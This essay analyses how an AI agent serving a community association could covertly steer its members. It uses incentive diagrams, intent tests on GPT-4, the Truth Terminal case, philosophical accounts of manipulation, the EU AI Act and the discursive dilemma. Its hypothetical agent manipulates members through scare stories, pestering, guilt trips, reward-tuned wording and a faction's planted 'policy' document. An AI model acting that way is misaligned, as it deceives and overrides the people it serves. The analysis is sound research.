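The post about falls is the better choice for the agent. Everitt and colleagues ask whether it is better because of what it does to opinion. In their terms, there is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal behaviour $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ gives

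$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid \mathbf{pa}],$$

where $\mathbf{pa}$ is what the agent knows when it decides. The term $U_{X_d}$ is the reward the agent would get if $X$ were as $d$ would have left it and everything else followed from the decision actually made. In the example, $X$ is opinion and $d$ is the neutral post. If the agent posts about falls but opinion stays where the neutral post would have left it, the agent gets 30 − 5 = 25 approvals instead of 41. The two numbers differ, so there is an incentive to control opinion.

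Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible exactly when the diagram contains a path of arrows from the decision through $X$ to the reward, so a developer can check for one without knowing the numbers. A developer who wants the agent to earn approval without shifting opinion can cut the path, for example by rewarding the agent for the approval that a separate model predicts from the members' original opinions. In the example, the neutral post would then earn 30 and the post about falls 25, so the agent would do best to stay neutral. This works only if the model predicts how members with their original opinions would react. Kenton and colleagues point out in a similar case that developers usually build such models from past behaviour, which already includes people's reactions to what the system showed them, so the incentive to influence people can return.

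Everitt and colleagues distinguish this from a *response incentive*, which exists when every optimal behaviour depends on some variable. A crowd-instructed agent should have a response incentive on what its members thought before it wrote to them, since otherwise it has no reason to find out. An agent that depends on their approval may well have both incentives, because it gains by learning what the members think and also by changing it. Careful listening therefore doesn't show that the agent leaves their opinions alone.

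A diagram can't show how strong an incentive is, so an incentive to win over one member looks the same as an incentive to win over sixteen. An agent may also fail to act on an incentive it has. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, list limited data, insufficient training and low capacity among the reasons. They also note that an agent may influence people without any reward for doing so, because it has learned to imitate manipulative text from the internet. They treat incentive and intent as separate features of manipulation, alongside covertness and harm.

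### Intent

An agent acts with *intent* if part of its reason for choosing an act is to bring about a particular effect. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose testing for this by imagining that the effect would happen whatever the agent did. If some other act would then be just as good for the agent, it chose its original act in order to bring about the effect.

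They illustrate this with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were doomed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he didn't intend to destroy it, even though he knew that he would. (This is what lawyers call direct intent. A notion of indirect intent would also cover side effects that Bob was almost certain to cause.)

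For the agent's post, the question is whether it would still have written about falls if opinion had been going to shift anyway. Suppose 46 members were going to favour lighting in any case. The neutral post would now get 46 approvals and the post about falls only 41, because of the five members who dislike its tone. In symbols, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}[U_{O_\pi}],$$

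where $\pi$ is the actual post, $\hat{\pi}$ the alternative, and $O_\pi$ means that opinion stays where the actual post put it. Since 41 is less than 46, an agent that chose its post by counting approvals intended to shift opinion. It did not intend to annoy the five. If they were going to be annoyed anyway, the post about falls would still win by 41 to 25.

Now suppose the members told the agent last year to report every accident. It writes the same post, with the same effect on the vote, but it would have written it even if opinion had already moved, so the shift in opinion is a side effect. Some agents will have several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Ward and colleagues deal with this by holding several effects fixed together, as long as each is needed.

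An earlier definition, by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), compared the agent's choice with alternatives in much the same way. But as Ward and colleagues describe it, an agent intends an outcome only if that outcome is among the best it could get. They give the example of a recommender that maximises watch time and whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The earlier definition counts this outcome as intended because it is the best possible result for the recommender, even though the recommender can't put anyone to sleep. It doesn't count the viewing that the recommender does bring about with addictive videos. Under the newer test, an agent can't intend what would have happened regardless. If a real accident turns all the members towards lighting before they read the post, the agent did not intend that, however well it suits its objective.

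All of this assumes that one knows what the agent believes and values, which is rarely the case. Ward and colleagues therefore also give a version for outside observers, which checks whether the agent changes its behaviour when the effect is guaranteed to happen anyway. They tried it on GPT-4, an older model, by telling it to get a user to say "banana". The model dropped hints about yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana first, but carried on when the user mentioned an apple. By this test, it intended to elicit "banana" and not "apple".

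Another of their trials shows that the results can be hard to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives and stopped because the user already knew how. Ward and colleagues offer two readings and don't choose between them. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user mentioned C-4, in which case the test is wrong and GPT-4 never intended to teach anyone. Or it may have known what it was translating, and the mention of C-4 made it give harmlessness more weight relative to helpfulness. In that case the teaching may have been intentional, as the test implies. Someone who tells the association's agent that "opinion has already shifted towards lighting" would face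 a similar difficulty. The message may also remind the agent that its summaries influence votes, and the agent may write a more careful summary for that reason.

### Where the aim came from

GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" only because the researchers had told it to. An agent can pass a test of intent while pursuing someone else's goal, so the members also need to know where the goal came from. It could have come from at least four sources.

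*The operator set it.* The developer writes "increase lamp sales" into the agent's standing instructions. The instructions need not mention accidents, because an agent that can plan will work out that worried members buy lamps. Ward and colleagues saw a simple form of this when they told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first. The operator is still responsible for intermediate aims like these, even ones it never thought of.

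*Training on approval produced the aim.* Nobody at the developer wants to change the members' opinions, but doing so earned the agent more reward, as in the three-node example. This is the aim that can most plausibly be called the agent's own. The developer might be appalled to learn of it, and telling the agent to stop may not remove it.

*A persona or context suggested the goal.* If the members ask the agent to write in the voice of their late founder, who campaigned for street lamps all his life, the agent may start campaigning too. The goal may last only as long as the role.

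*A faction supplied the goal.* The lighting bloc sends the agent a document titled "safety policy", which says that summaries must always mention falls. The agent mistakes this for an instruction from the whole association and follows it. The goal did come from members, but only from 30 of them, and the other 60 don't know about it.

One can look for the source of an aim by changing one thing at a time, as before. If the agent stops writing about falls when somebody removes the bloc's document, the document was at least part of the cause. The same goes for the operator's instructions and the persona. An aim that persists through all three changes probably comes from training.

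When an operator or a faction supplies the aim, the agent may be just a tool that one group of people uses to control another. Calling the agent autonomous then helps whoever supplied the aim. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, warns that an easily copied artefact given responsibility would become "just a vector of power for capital". She is writing about legal personhood for machines, but the worry also applies to everyday blame. If the members blame the agent for the lamps, they may never ask about the commission.

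The clearest case of this is a swarm of AI personas with a hidden operator. A company might run 300 accounts, each with its own name, hobbies and writing style, on an online forum where the association's members discuss the fund. The personas chat about football and gardening and occasionally mention a fall on a dark path. The members come to believe that their neighbours increasingly favour lighting, and instruct their agent accordingly. The agent may not be at fault, since it collected the votes and followed them. The company is in control whether or not each persona has goals or passes Ward and colleagues' test, because it could make them all promote gardens instead.

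### Truth Terminal

Real cases are more complicated because several people and systems contribute to one result. The best-known case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X that seemed to have made its own fortune. Andy Ayrey, a researcher and artist from New Zealand, created it. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's interview *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, he built it from an openly available Llama model and trained it further on conversations with a modified version of the chatbot Claude Opus. It posted crude jokes, ideas about how memes spread, and a mock religion based on a notorious obscene image from the early internet.

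In July 2024, Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm a16z, gave the bot about $50,000 in Bitcoin. That October, cryptocurrency traders created a token called Goatseus Maximus, or GOAT, in response to the bot's posts. The posts kept spreading the joke behind the token. GOAT's price rose steeply, and the tokens allotted to the bot were soon worth more than a million dollars.

Many reports credited the bot with acting on its own. The Donut's *How a bot created a new “meme religion”* (2024) called it the first known autonomous AI millionaire, and IQ.wiki's article *Andy Ayrey* claims that the bot manages its account and generates content "without human involvement". But the Daily Dot doubted that the bot had got rich on its own and attributed the money in its wallet to donations from traders, and the newsletter brainwormsusa called the reality "more prosaic".

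Ayrey's description fits the sceptical reports better. CIP describes the bot as having "limited autonomy" to post, and Ayrey said in the interview that he selects among branches of the model's output and picks out the salient parts. He was unsure whether "the agent" was in the model, the ideas, or the bot as a whole. This uncertainty is reasonable. If a model writes ten drafts, one of which mentions a token, and a person always posts that one, followers will see a determined promoter, although the other nine drafts were about something else. A measure of goal-directedness applied to the account would reflect the person's choices as well as the model's. Ayrey has been open about making selections, but it is unclear how much they skewed the posts.

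Ayrey also handled the money. MDZ's *Un meme, una inteligencia artificial millonaria y la nueva religión de internet* describes the bot as posting autonomously, but its account of the grant suggests otherwise. When Andreessen asked for a Bitcoin address, the bot made one up, and money sent there would have been lost. Ayrey created a real wallet and corrected the post. The bot may still have had an aim, since an agent can intend something and bungle it, but it could not have received the grant without Ayrey.

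The bot wrote the text, or at least the drafts, and the text influenced people. Ayrey told CIP that the bot's humour persuaded him to act on its behalf. The bot also published a list of things it wanted, which included money for a book and its own servers. But it had learned to talk like this from material that Ayrey had assembled, so these wishes most likely came from the persona. The bot was already posting about the meme before the token existed, so the token's price can't have been the reason for those posts. Its later posts might have depended on the price. Testing this would require comparing what the model writes when told that the token has soared with what it writes when told that it has collapsed, with nobody choosing among the drafts. None of these reports describes such a comparison.

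The evidence doesn't establish that the episode was covert control by an AI. The bot wasn't meant to follow a crowd's instructions, and the traders used its posts for their own purpose. Those posts could help make a token valuable whether or not the bot intended to enrich anyone.

### If agents have no goals

Some people would say that looking for an agent's own goals is a mistake, because language models don't have any. Ward and colleagues cite the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who warns against applying words like "believes" and "intends" to such systems. Even Ayrey told CIP that language models simulate people well and that users don't realise they are speaking to "a mirror of sorts". On this view, Truth Terminal only simulated wanting its own servers.

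The sceptics may be right about what goes on inside these models, and Kenton and colleagues' test doesn't settle that because it concerns only how behaviour would change. But several questions that matter to a crowd don't depend on the answer. If the developer rewards the agent for approval, and approval depends on opinions that the agent can change, there is an incentive to change them, which the developer can find and remove without a theory of the agent's mind. Carroll and colleagues stress that ascribing intent to a system does not absolve its designers of the responsibility to make it safe. The same must be true when nobody ascribes intent to the system. If an operator wrote the aim into the instructions, the operator's intent is enough, without having to establish the agent's.

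Intent does matter for predicting what happens after a repair. Suppose the members forbid the agent from mentioning falls in its summaries. If the agent mentioned them only out of habit, the ban solves the problem. If it mentioned them to get lamps bought, it may look for another way, such as asking each member how safe they feel at night before asking how they would like to spend the fund. A frozen agent that can't switch methods won't do this, but its next version might if the developer keeps training it for lamp sales.

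The definition is harder to apply when nobody, including the agent, has an aim. Suppose the agent dwells on falls because its training text included many local newspapers, which report accidents more often than pleasant afternoons in gardens. Nobody asked for this habit or rewarded it, and its causes would have been the same if lamps had lost. The association still ends up with lamps that most members would not otherwise have chosen, and they still don't know why. This isn't covert control, because no one is in control, but the members would still want it fixed.

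## What counts as manipulation by an AI agent

If the members learned how much the agent had emphasized falls in its summaries, many would say that it had manipulated them, and some would still say so after hearing that nobody had planned the emphasis. Whether they would be right depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers have debated since at least the 1970s without agreeing.

Definitions of manipulation mostly exclude rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh for themselves, and coercion, which leaves them only one option they could sensibly take. Manipulation is some other kind of influence, but much of the other influence people use is innocent, such as wearing a good suit to an interview. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) lists ten everyday tactics that people call manipulative, including exaggerating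 the advantages of an option, nagging, inducing guilt, threatening to sulk, and making somebody doubt their own judgement. These tactics have no obvious feature in common, and most definitions fit some of them much better than others.

Three things the association's agent could do illustrate the differences. In each case, members initially prefer the garden to lighting by 60 to 30, then sixteen garden supporters switch and lighting wins 46 to 44.

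- *The scare story.* The agent wants lighting to win. It posts a true report of a robbery on an unlit street in a city 200 miles away. There has never been a robbery on the association's own paths. The post doesn't mention that, or why the agent picked this story.
- *The pestering.* The agent tells everyone that it wants lighting to win and messages each member five times a day to ask for their vote. It says nothing false. After a week, sixteen members switch so that the messages will stop.
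- *The tuned wording.* Training has rewarded the agent for posts that members approve of. Its posts now call lighting "getting our neighbours home safely" and the garden "an ongoing maintenance commitment". The agent has no plan to mislead anyone and doesn't work out what its phrases do to people's opinions. It uses them because similar phrases earned approval before.

### A true story that frightens people

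*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand what was affecting them.

The scare story probably counts as manipulation. People tend to give a vivid crime more weight than its rarity warrants, and the agent relied on that without saying so. But a member who asked why she was reading about a city 200 miles away might easily have guessed the reason, in which case the influence wasn't covert enough to count.

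The account works best for influences that people overlook. Susser and colleagues think that a cafeteria manager who puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating the customers, though perhaps justifiably. Nutrition labels, by contrast, are open and help people think. The account also explains why people feel played when they discover that somebody has manipulated them. They realise they didn't understand their own motives when they acted.

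Other philosophers define manipulation by its effect on reasoning. Under the strict definition, manipulation bypasses reasoning altogether, as a subliminal "Drink Coke" message would if such messages worked as well as people imagine. But the members do think about the robbery before they vote, so their reasoning has not been bypassed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that none of its ten tactics would count as manipulation either. A looser definition that covers any non-rational influence includes too much, such as graphic warnings about smoking and appeals to imagine yourself in another person's place.

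Massimo Renzo's version avoids both problems. On his view, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, and do so by making use of people's reasoning. The scare story fits this view well, because the members are trying to respond to danger and the agent has given them a wrong impression of how much there is. But it is hard to say which reasons matter. A member who has been nervous in the dark since childhood has a reason to want lamps whatever the crime figures are, and it isn't obvious whether the story distorted her reasons or reminded her of them.

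Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and fear should match the danger. Manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of such standards. Shakespeare's Iago, the classic example, gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion. The account also explains how someone can manipulate with the truth. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a person who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real, recent crashes. Similarly, the robbery post leaves members with a true belief about a distant city and too much fear of their own paths.

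Philosophers who hold this view disagree about whose standards count. Noggle (1996) holds that a manipulator tries to induce a state of mind that the *manipulator* regards as faulty. Others say that the state has to be faulty in fact. Suppose the agent has confused the association's crime figures with those of a rougher district, and so believes the members should be much more frightened than they are. On Noggle's version, its post is an honest warning. On the objective version, the post is manipulation, even though the agent was trying to inform people. The philosopher Anne Barnhill thinks that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. The objective version has a practical advantage for judging AI agents, because one can check the post against the crime figures without having to establish what the agent believes.

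### Pestering in plain sight

None of this explains the pestering well. The agent hides nothing, so on the hidden-influence view it is not manipulating anyone, yet nagging is one of the most familiar tactics on the encyclopedia's list. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who openly tempt others or make them feel guilty have usually tried to conceal the strategy and failed. On their view, such people are strictly speaking manipulative because they keep trying, but they succeed only when their target is unaware. That may be true of some guilt trips, but it doesn't fit an agent that announces what it wants or a teenager who nags for a new phone, since neither is trying to conceal anything.

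It is also hard to find a trick here. The members who gave in may have no false beliefs about lamps and no misplaced fears, and their annoyance is a reasonable response to five messages a day.

In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an account that fits better. They describe a patient who isn't convinced that he should take a drug but takes it because the doctor has made clear that she will be upset if he refuses. This isn't coercion, because he could resist, but resisting would be awkward. They define manipulation as this kind of pressure, which falls short of coercion. The account works best for nagging and emotional blackmail. It doesn't cover the scare story, which puts no pressure on anybody, so most of its defenders claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

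Even that may be too broad. If the association charged members a small fine for failing to vote, it would be pressuring them but hardly manipulating them. In 1978, Joel Rudinow suggested that pressure is manipulative only when the manipulator directs it at a supposed weakness in the target. This would exclude the fine but include messaging a woman who can't bear unanswered messages. His full definition is that manipulation works either by deception or by playing on a weakness. It covers more cases than rival definitions, but it's unclear why one word should apply to two such different things.

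Noggle's more recent answer, from 2025, is that trickery and pressure both induce mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, while pressure works when people act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call *akrasia*. On this account, the same messages can manipulate one member and not another. If a member thinks she ought to keep supporting the garden but gives in anyway, the agent has manipulated her. Another member never cared much about either project and sensibly decides that he cares more about stopping the messages than about his vote. He has made no mistake, so the agent hasn't manipulated him. Whether pressure usually works through akrasia is still an open question.

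### Wording that wins approval

The tuned wording is harder for all these accounts, because most of them define manipulation as something a person does intentionally, or at least attempts. Michael Klenk (2022) sets a weaker condition. In his view, manipulators influence people without caring whether their method reveals reasons for those people to do, think or feel as the manipulators wish, so they don't need to have planned any deception.

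Suppose a plain post giving the price of the lamps and the accident record would earn 38 approvals, and one about getting neighbours home safely would earn 52. The agent writes the second, but it would have written the plain post if that would have earned 55. It chooses the post that would earn more approvals, regardless of whether it tells members something relevant to their choice. That seems a good description of what is wrong with the tuned wording, and perhaps with much advertising.

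But it has the odd consequence that an agent that writes the plain post only because it earns 55 approvals seems to be manipulating the members by giving them the price and the accident record, since the agent is still disregarding whether the post reveals reasons. One could accept this and say that the members were lucky. It is harder to accept that people who wear a good suit to an interview, without considering whether it reveals any reason to hire them, are manipulating the interviewer.

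A developer might defend the tuned wording by saying that the agent has to use some wording. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, make the same point about surgeons. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90 percent survive than when they hear that 10 percent die, and the surgeon has to mention one figure first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of Jones, who is on a subway car so packed that passengers cannot avoid bumping into each other. This does not entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make the rival late for his interview. The tuned wording falls somewhere between an accidental bump and a deliberate one, because nobody aimed the phrases at the members but training kept the ones that worked.

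| Account | Scare story | Pestering | Tuned wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | Yes, unless members could easily see why the agent chose it | No | No, because the agent lacks intent |
| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | No | No | No |
| Interfering with people's response to reasons | Yes | Probably, since they vote for reasons unrelated to lamps | No, because the agent lacks intent |
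| Trickery, by the manipulator's own standards | Yes, if the agent knows that the fear is excessive | No | No, because the agent attempts nothing |
| Pressure | No | Yes | No |
| Inducing a mistake | Yes | Only for members who act against their better judgement | Possibly, if the phrases cause mistakes |
| Disregard for reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a trained habit can amount to disregard |

Some philosophers conclude from disagreements like these that no definition will work. Shlomo Cohen (2025) treats manipulation as a cluster of features with no sharp boundary, since an influence can have features such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency to varying degrees.

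### What exactly is hidden

Secrecy matters to several of these accounts and to the definition of covert control. An agent can hide the *existence*, *method* or *purpose* of an influence. It hides the existence if members think that the secretary writes the weekly summary when the agent does. It hides the method if members know that the agent writes the summary and prefers lighting, but not that it sends parents a story about a child and pensioners a story about a pensioner. It hides the purpose if members know all about the stories but believe that the agent sends them out of concern for safety, when the aim is to earn the developer a commission on lamps.

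Some philosophers think a hidden purpose is essential to manipulation. Radim Belohrad (2019) writes that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield (2020) requires only that they can plausibly deny their intentions. Both descriptions fit Iago, who poses as Othello's friend, but not the teenager who wants a phone.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, favour a definition from earlier researchers that adds the *effects* of an influence to the things people may not notice. For example, a member may recognise the robbery post as an attempt to scare her and know about the commission, but still be quite sure, wrongly, that the post isn't affecting her.

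Revealing one of these things can leave the others hidden. A notice saying that an AI wrote the summary reveals the existence of the agent's influence but not its method or purpose. Some readers may not grasp even that much. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, cites a study in which some users still thought a chatbot was human after it had been explicitly identified as a chatbot. He also argues that such labels may increase people's trust in a system, which would make people easier to influence.

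A guilt trip can be fully open. Suppose the agent writes to a member, "I have looked after your fund for two years, and you won't even give me this one vote." She knows that the agent is trying to influence her, how, and why, and may even notice that the attempt is working. She may still feel bad enough to switch. Most people would call this manipulation. Franklin and colleagues treat covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warn that relying on it can go wrong with guilt trips.

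Covert control, as provisionally defined, is steering that works in a way the crowd does not know about. Hiding an influence or its method clearly meets that condition. Hiding its purpose meets the condition only if the influence depends on the secret. For example, if members would disregard the robbery story once they learned of the commission, the story works partly because they don't know about it. Pestering and open guilt trips don't meet the condition, however manipulative they are, because members can see what is happening. They can also mute the agent. The tuned wording may well meet this condition and the others, since it decided the vote, most members don't know how the phrases were produced, and the aim came from the training process. It could therefore be covert control even though it would not count as manipulation under most accounts in the table. This means members can ask whether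 they have lost control of the fund without first defining manipulation.

### Four things to measure

Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying which feature of an influence people object to and asking whether that feature is a problem. Carroll and colleagues take a similar approach to AI systems, describing four axes along which definitions of manipulation vary: whether a system has an incentive to change people, whether it acts with intent, how covert the influence is, and whether it does harm.

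*Incentives.* Causal influence diagrams, such as the one that ran from the agent's post through opinion to approval, can be used to look for incentives. Carroll and colleagues add that looking only at the agent's objective would miss habits it has picked up by imitation. The analyst also has to decide what belongs in the diagram. Members' beliefs and wishes might need separate nodes or might be inseparable, and the agent may represent the world in categories that match neither. The period over which the agent collects rewards also matters, because an agent that maximises approval over a year has more opportunities for slow influence than one that maximises it post by post. When Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023, nobody had applied these diagrams to language models.

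One criterion for manipulation is *intent*, measured by whether the system behaves as if it were planning how an act will affect some objective. This is hard to apply because it requires finding out what a system believes and values, and there is no consensus on what counts as planning. But a definition that leaves out intent could include accidents. A system may try random actions while learning, and one of these might happen to be covert and harmful, and even be rewarded. Carroll and colleagues think it too lax to call such an accident manipulation.

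One way to measure covertness is to ask people whether they knew what the system was doing, though they may be mistaken, and a question such as "Did the agent try to change your vote?" invites them to say yes. Another is to measure how well people understand the system in general, on the assumption that influence is harder to hide from people who understand it. That standard is hard to meet because even the developers don't fully understand how their models work.

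Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that people who are aware of an influence have been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. The pestering doesn't fit this division. The members are aware of it and don't assent, but they haven't been coerced under the definition that Carroll and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Allen Wood, in which the coercer leaves only one acceptable choice, because they can still vote for the garden and put up with the messages.

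An act harms people if they would have been better off without it, so measuring harm requires estimating what would have happened otherwise. Suppose support for lighting rose from 30 members in September to 46 in December, but would have reached 38 anyway because the evenings grew darker. The agent then accounts for eight of the new supporters, not all sixteen. Those eight still decided the vote, since lighting would otherwise have lost by 52 to 38. Estimating the 38 requires deciding what "without the agent" means, which could be no summary, a summary by the secretary, or a summary by a different agent. Even when that number is settled, people will disagree about whether wanting lamps left those eight members worse off.

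Some researchers would avoid that argument by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. Carroll and colleagues object that a program choosing exercises for mathematics students is supposed to change what the students believe.

Harm is also a poor guide to whether manipulation is wrong. Changing the default on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations because people tend to leave the form as it is. That saves lives, but one can still object that it exploits people's inertia. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Many hold instead that it is wrong unless something outweighs or cancels the objection, as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she hid a bomb.

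Running the experiments would also be difficult. The members could open a few fake accounts and record what the agent sends them, but fake members have no opinions to change, and opening the accounts may breach the user agreement. A laboratory study with volunteers can measure changes of opinion, though running it long enough to catch slow influence is expensive. Studying the real agent and its members would be the most informative, but the developer has little reason to allow it.

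### The European Union's ban

Lawmakers have had to choose a test without waiting for philosophers to agree. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits companies and others from selling, deploying or using certain manipulative systems. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the official wording, which comes down to five conditions:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
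2. Its use has "the objective, or the effect" of substantially distorting how somebody behaves, whether that is one person or a "group of persons".
3. It does this by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
5. This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them, to another person or to a group of persons.

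The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days later. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the guidelines are not binding and that applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, one of the Commission's examples is a system that flashes images or text during a video too quickly for the conscious mind to register. This is close to what philosophers mean by bypassing reason in the strict sense. An agent that writes ordinary posts would instead have to fall under the words "manipulative or deceptive", and most of the disagreement is about those words.

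The word "effect" makes the law broader than most of the philosophical accounts, because it covers distortions of behaviour that nobody intended. But the word "purposefully" in the first condition seems to bring intent back in, and the article leaves unclear whose purpose counts. The scare story clearly meets the condition if the agent's own purpose counts, or if its developer chose the strategy. In the case of the tuned wording, the developer intended only to reward approval, and the agent intended nothing. Franklin and colleagues, commenting on the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, which used nearly the same language, proposed interpreting "purposefully" in terms of behaviour. Under the test they cite, a system aims at an outcome if it had alternatives, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its act will bring it about, and benefits from it. The tuned wording fails even this test,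 because the agent doesn't predict how its phrases will affect opinion.

The law's recitals explain its purpose. Under Recital 29, as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu, it may not be possible to assume an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion results from factors external to the AI system. A real robbery near the paths in the same week as the vote would presumably be such a factor.

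The phrase "group of persons" helps when the target is a crowd, because a lawyer would not have to show which sixteen members the scare story had swayed. It is less clear whether the article covers cases where every member makes an informed decision and only the group's decision goes wrong.

The harm threshold would keep all three of the agent's acts within the law, since nobody suffers significant harm from having lamps instead of a garden. That might change if the fund also paid for a sick member's home care and the scare story persuaded the others to spend the money on lamps. The agent would not have manipulated the sick member, but the article also counts harm to "another person". Even then, the pestering would be hard to prosecute, because the members who gave in were fully informed. The law also seems to require that the influence succeed, since somebody has to take a decision they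 would not otherwise have taken, whereas Noggle's 1996 account requires only an attempt.

Recital 29 includes harms that accumulate over time, which should help with an agent that reports to its crowd every week, but Krook doubts that the Act will prevent slow manipulation. He worries mainly about therapy chatbots, where a series of seemingly insignificant conversations may worsen a user's state of mind over months or years. Franklin and colleagues raised a related objection, that the draft protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. An agent could change what people want now and affect what they do only much later, and the final text still refers only to behaviour.

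Franklin and colleagues' own proposed definition of an "informed decision" has four parts, one of which is that the decision must be free of manipulation. That part is circular if the law identifies manipulation partly by its effect on informed decisions.

### Manipulation that nobody intended

In "Manipulative Machines", the philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson ask whether machines can manipulate people at all. People commonly say that a social media algorithm manipulates its users, although it presumably has no intentions. A natural response is to say that manipulation doesn't require intention, and that anything manipulates people if it influences their desires directly and bypasses their rational decision-making.

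Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a shorter version of the argument by Pepp and colleagues, describes a man called Daniel who suddenly wants to get drunk and relive the early excitement of a former relationship because of something another person does. The other person has influenced his desires directly and bypassed his reasoning, but has not manipulated him, so this kind of influence isn't enough for manipulation. Pepp and colleagues think that either philosophers can find an account that classes the algorithm as manipulative but not the person in Daniel's case, or people don't really know what they mean when they say that machines manipulate them. They are optimistic about finding such an account and develop one in which manipulation doesn't require intentions.

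One way to separate the two cases is to ask why the influence exists. The other person would have behaved the same way even if it had not affected Daniel. The association's agent uses its phrases because similar ones earned approval in training, and it would have learned different ones if members had reacted differently. The agent therefore meets the earlier condition that steering must *serve* an aim, which it can do without intent.

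With that condition added, several of the accounts can apply to an agent without intent. The objective version of trickery can, because it depends only on whether people end up with faulty beliefs or misplaced fears. Noggle's account of induced mistakes can too. The pressure account would be much too broad without the condition. A broken mailing script that sends the same reminder five times a day puts pressure on people, but it is only a nuisance. If training had kept the reminders because people gave in to them, calling them manipulation would be more natural.

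Klenk's account requires something like a state of mind, and a thermostat doesn't disregard people's reasons in any interesting sense. But we can define disregard by behaviour. If the agent chooses wording by how much approval it gets, whether or not the wording is informative, as in the example with 38, 52 and 55 approvals, then it disregards reasons in the sense that matters to the members.

The hidden-influence view, Renzo's view and Noggle's original version of trickery all require intention or an attempt, so they can apply to an agent that passes a behavioural test of intent, or to a developer who uses the agent as a tool, but not to the tuned wording. The philosopher Marcia Baron, cited by Carroll and colleagues, takes a middle position. She argues that manipulators need not be aware of intending to manipulate, as long as they intend to achieve some aim and are reckless about how. A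 developer who trains an agent to maximise approval and never checks how it earns that approval might fit her description.

An agent that has learned by imitation is harder to classify. It might copy the style of charity appeals from its training data and so make members feel guilty about dark paths. Nobody rewarded it for using guilt, and it would write the same way if the members never responded. But the people who wrote the original appeals used guilt because it worked on their readers. The habit therefore exists because it influenced people, though they were different people and the purpose was different, and it is unclear whether that should count as manipulation.

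## How a group can be steered when no member is deceived

Most accounts of manipulation focus on something that has gone wrong in an individual, such as a false belief, an exaggerated fear, or a choice against her better judgement. An agent can decide what the association does without causing any of these.

Suppose the members agree to repair an old playground if it is unsafe and the repair is affordable, and otherwise to leave it alone. Each bloc has looked at the swings and read the accounts.

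| | Is it unsafe? | Is the repair affordable? | Should we repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloc A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bloc B | Yes | No | No |
| Bloc C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 60–30 | Yes, 60–30 | No, 60–30 |

Each bloc's views are consistent, but the majority answers conflict with each other. If the agent asks about safety and cost, it gets a clear yes to both, applies the members' own policy and orders the repair. If it asks whether to repair the playground, it gets a clear no. Either way, the agent hasn't lied and every member has answered honestly.

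The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this the *discursive dilemma*. It first came up in discussions of courts. In an example from his *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the appellant was forced to confess. One judge accepts only the complaint about the evidence, another accepts only the one about the confession, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three therefore want a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for one.

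Voting on the reasons blocks the retrial but produces the repair in the association, because the judges' rule joins its conditions with "or" and the members' policy joins them with "and". An agent that wanted to spend money could exploit this by asking about the reasons under an "and" policy and about the conclusion under an "or" policy. It could credibly defend either choice. Moen (2023) notes in *Groups as fictional agents* that voting on the premises may be better for reaching decisions for the right reasons, while voting on the conclusion is more efficient.

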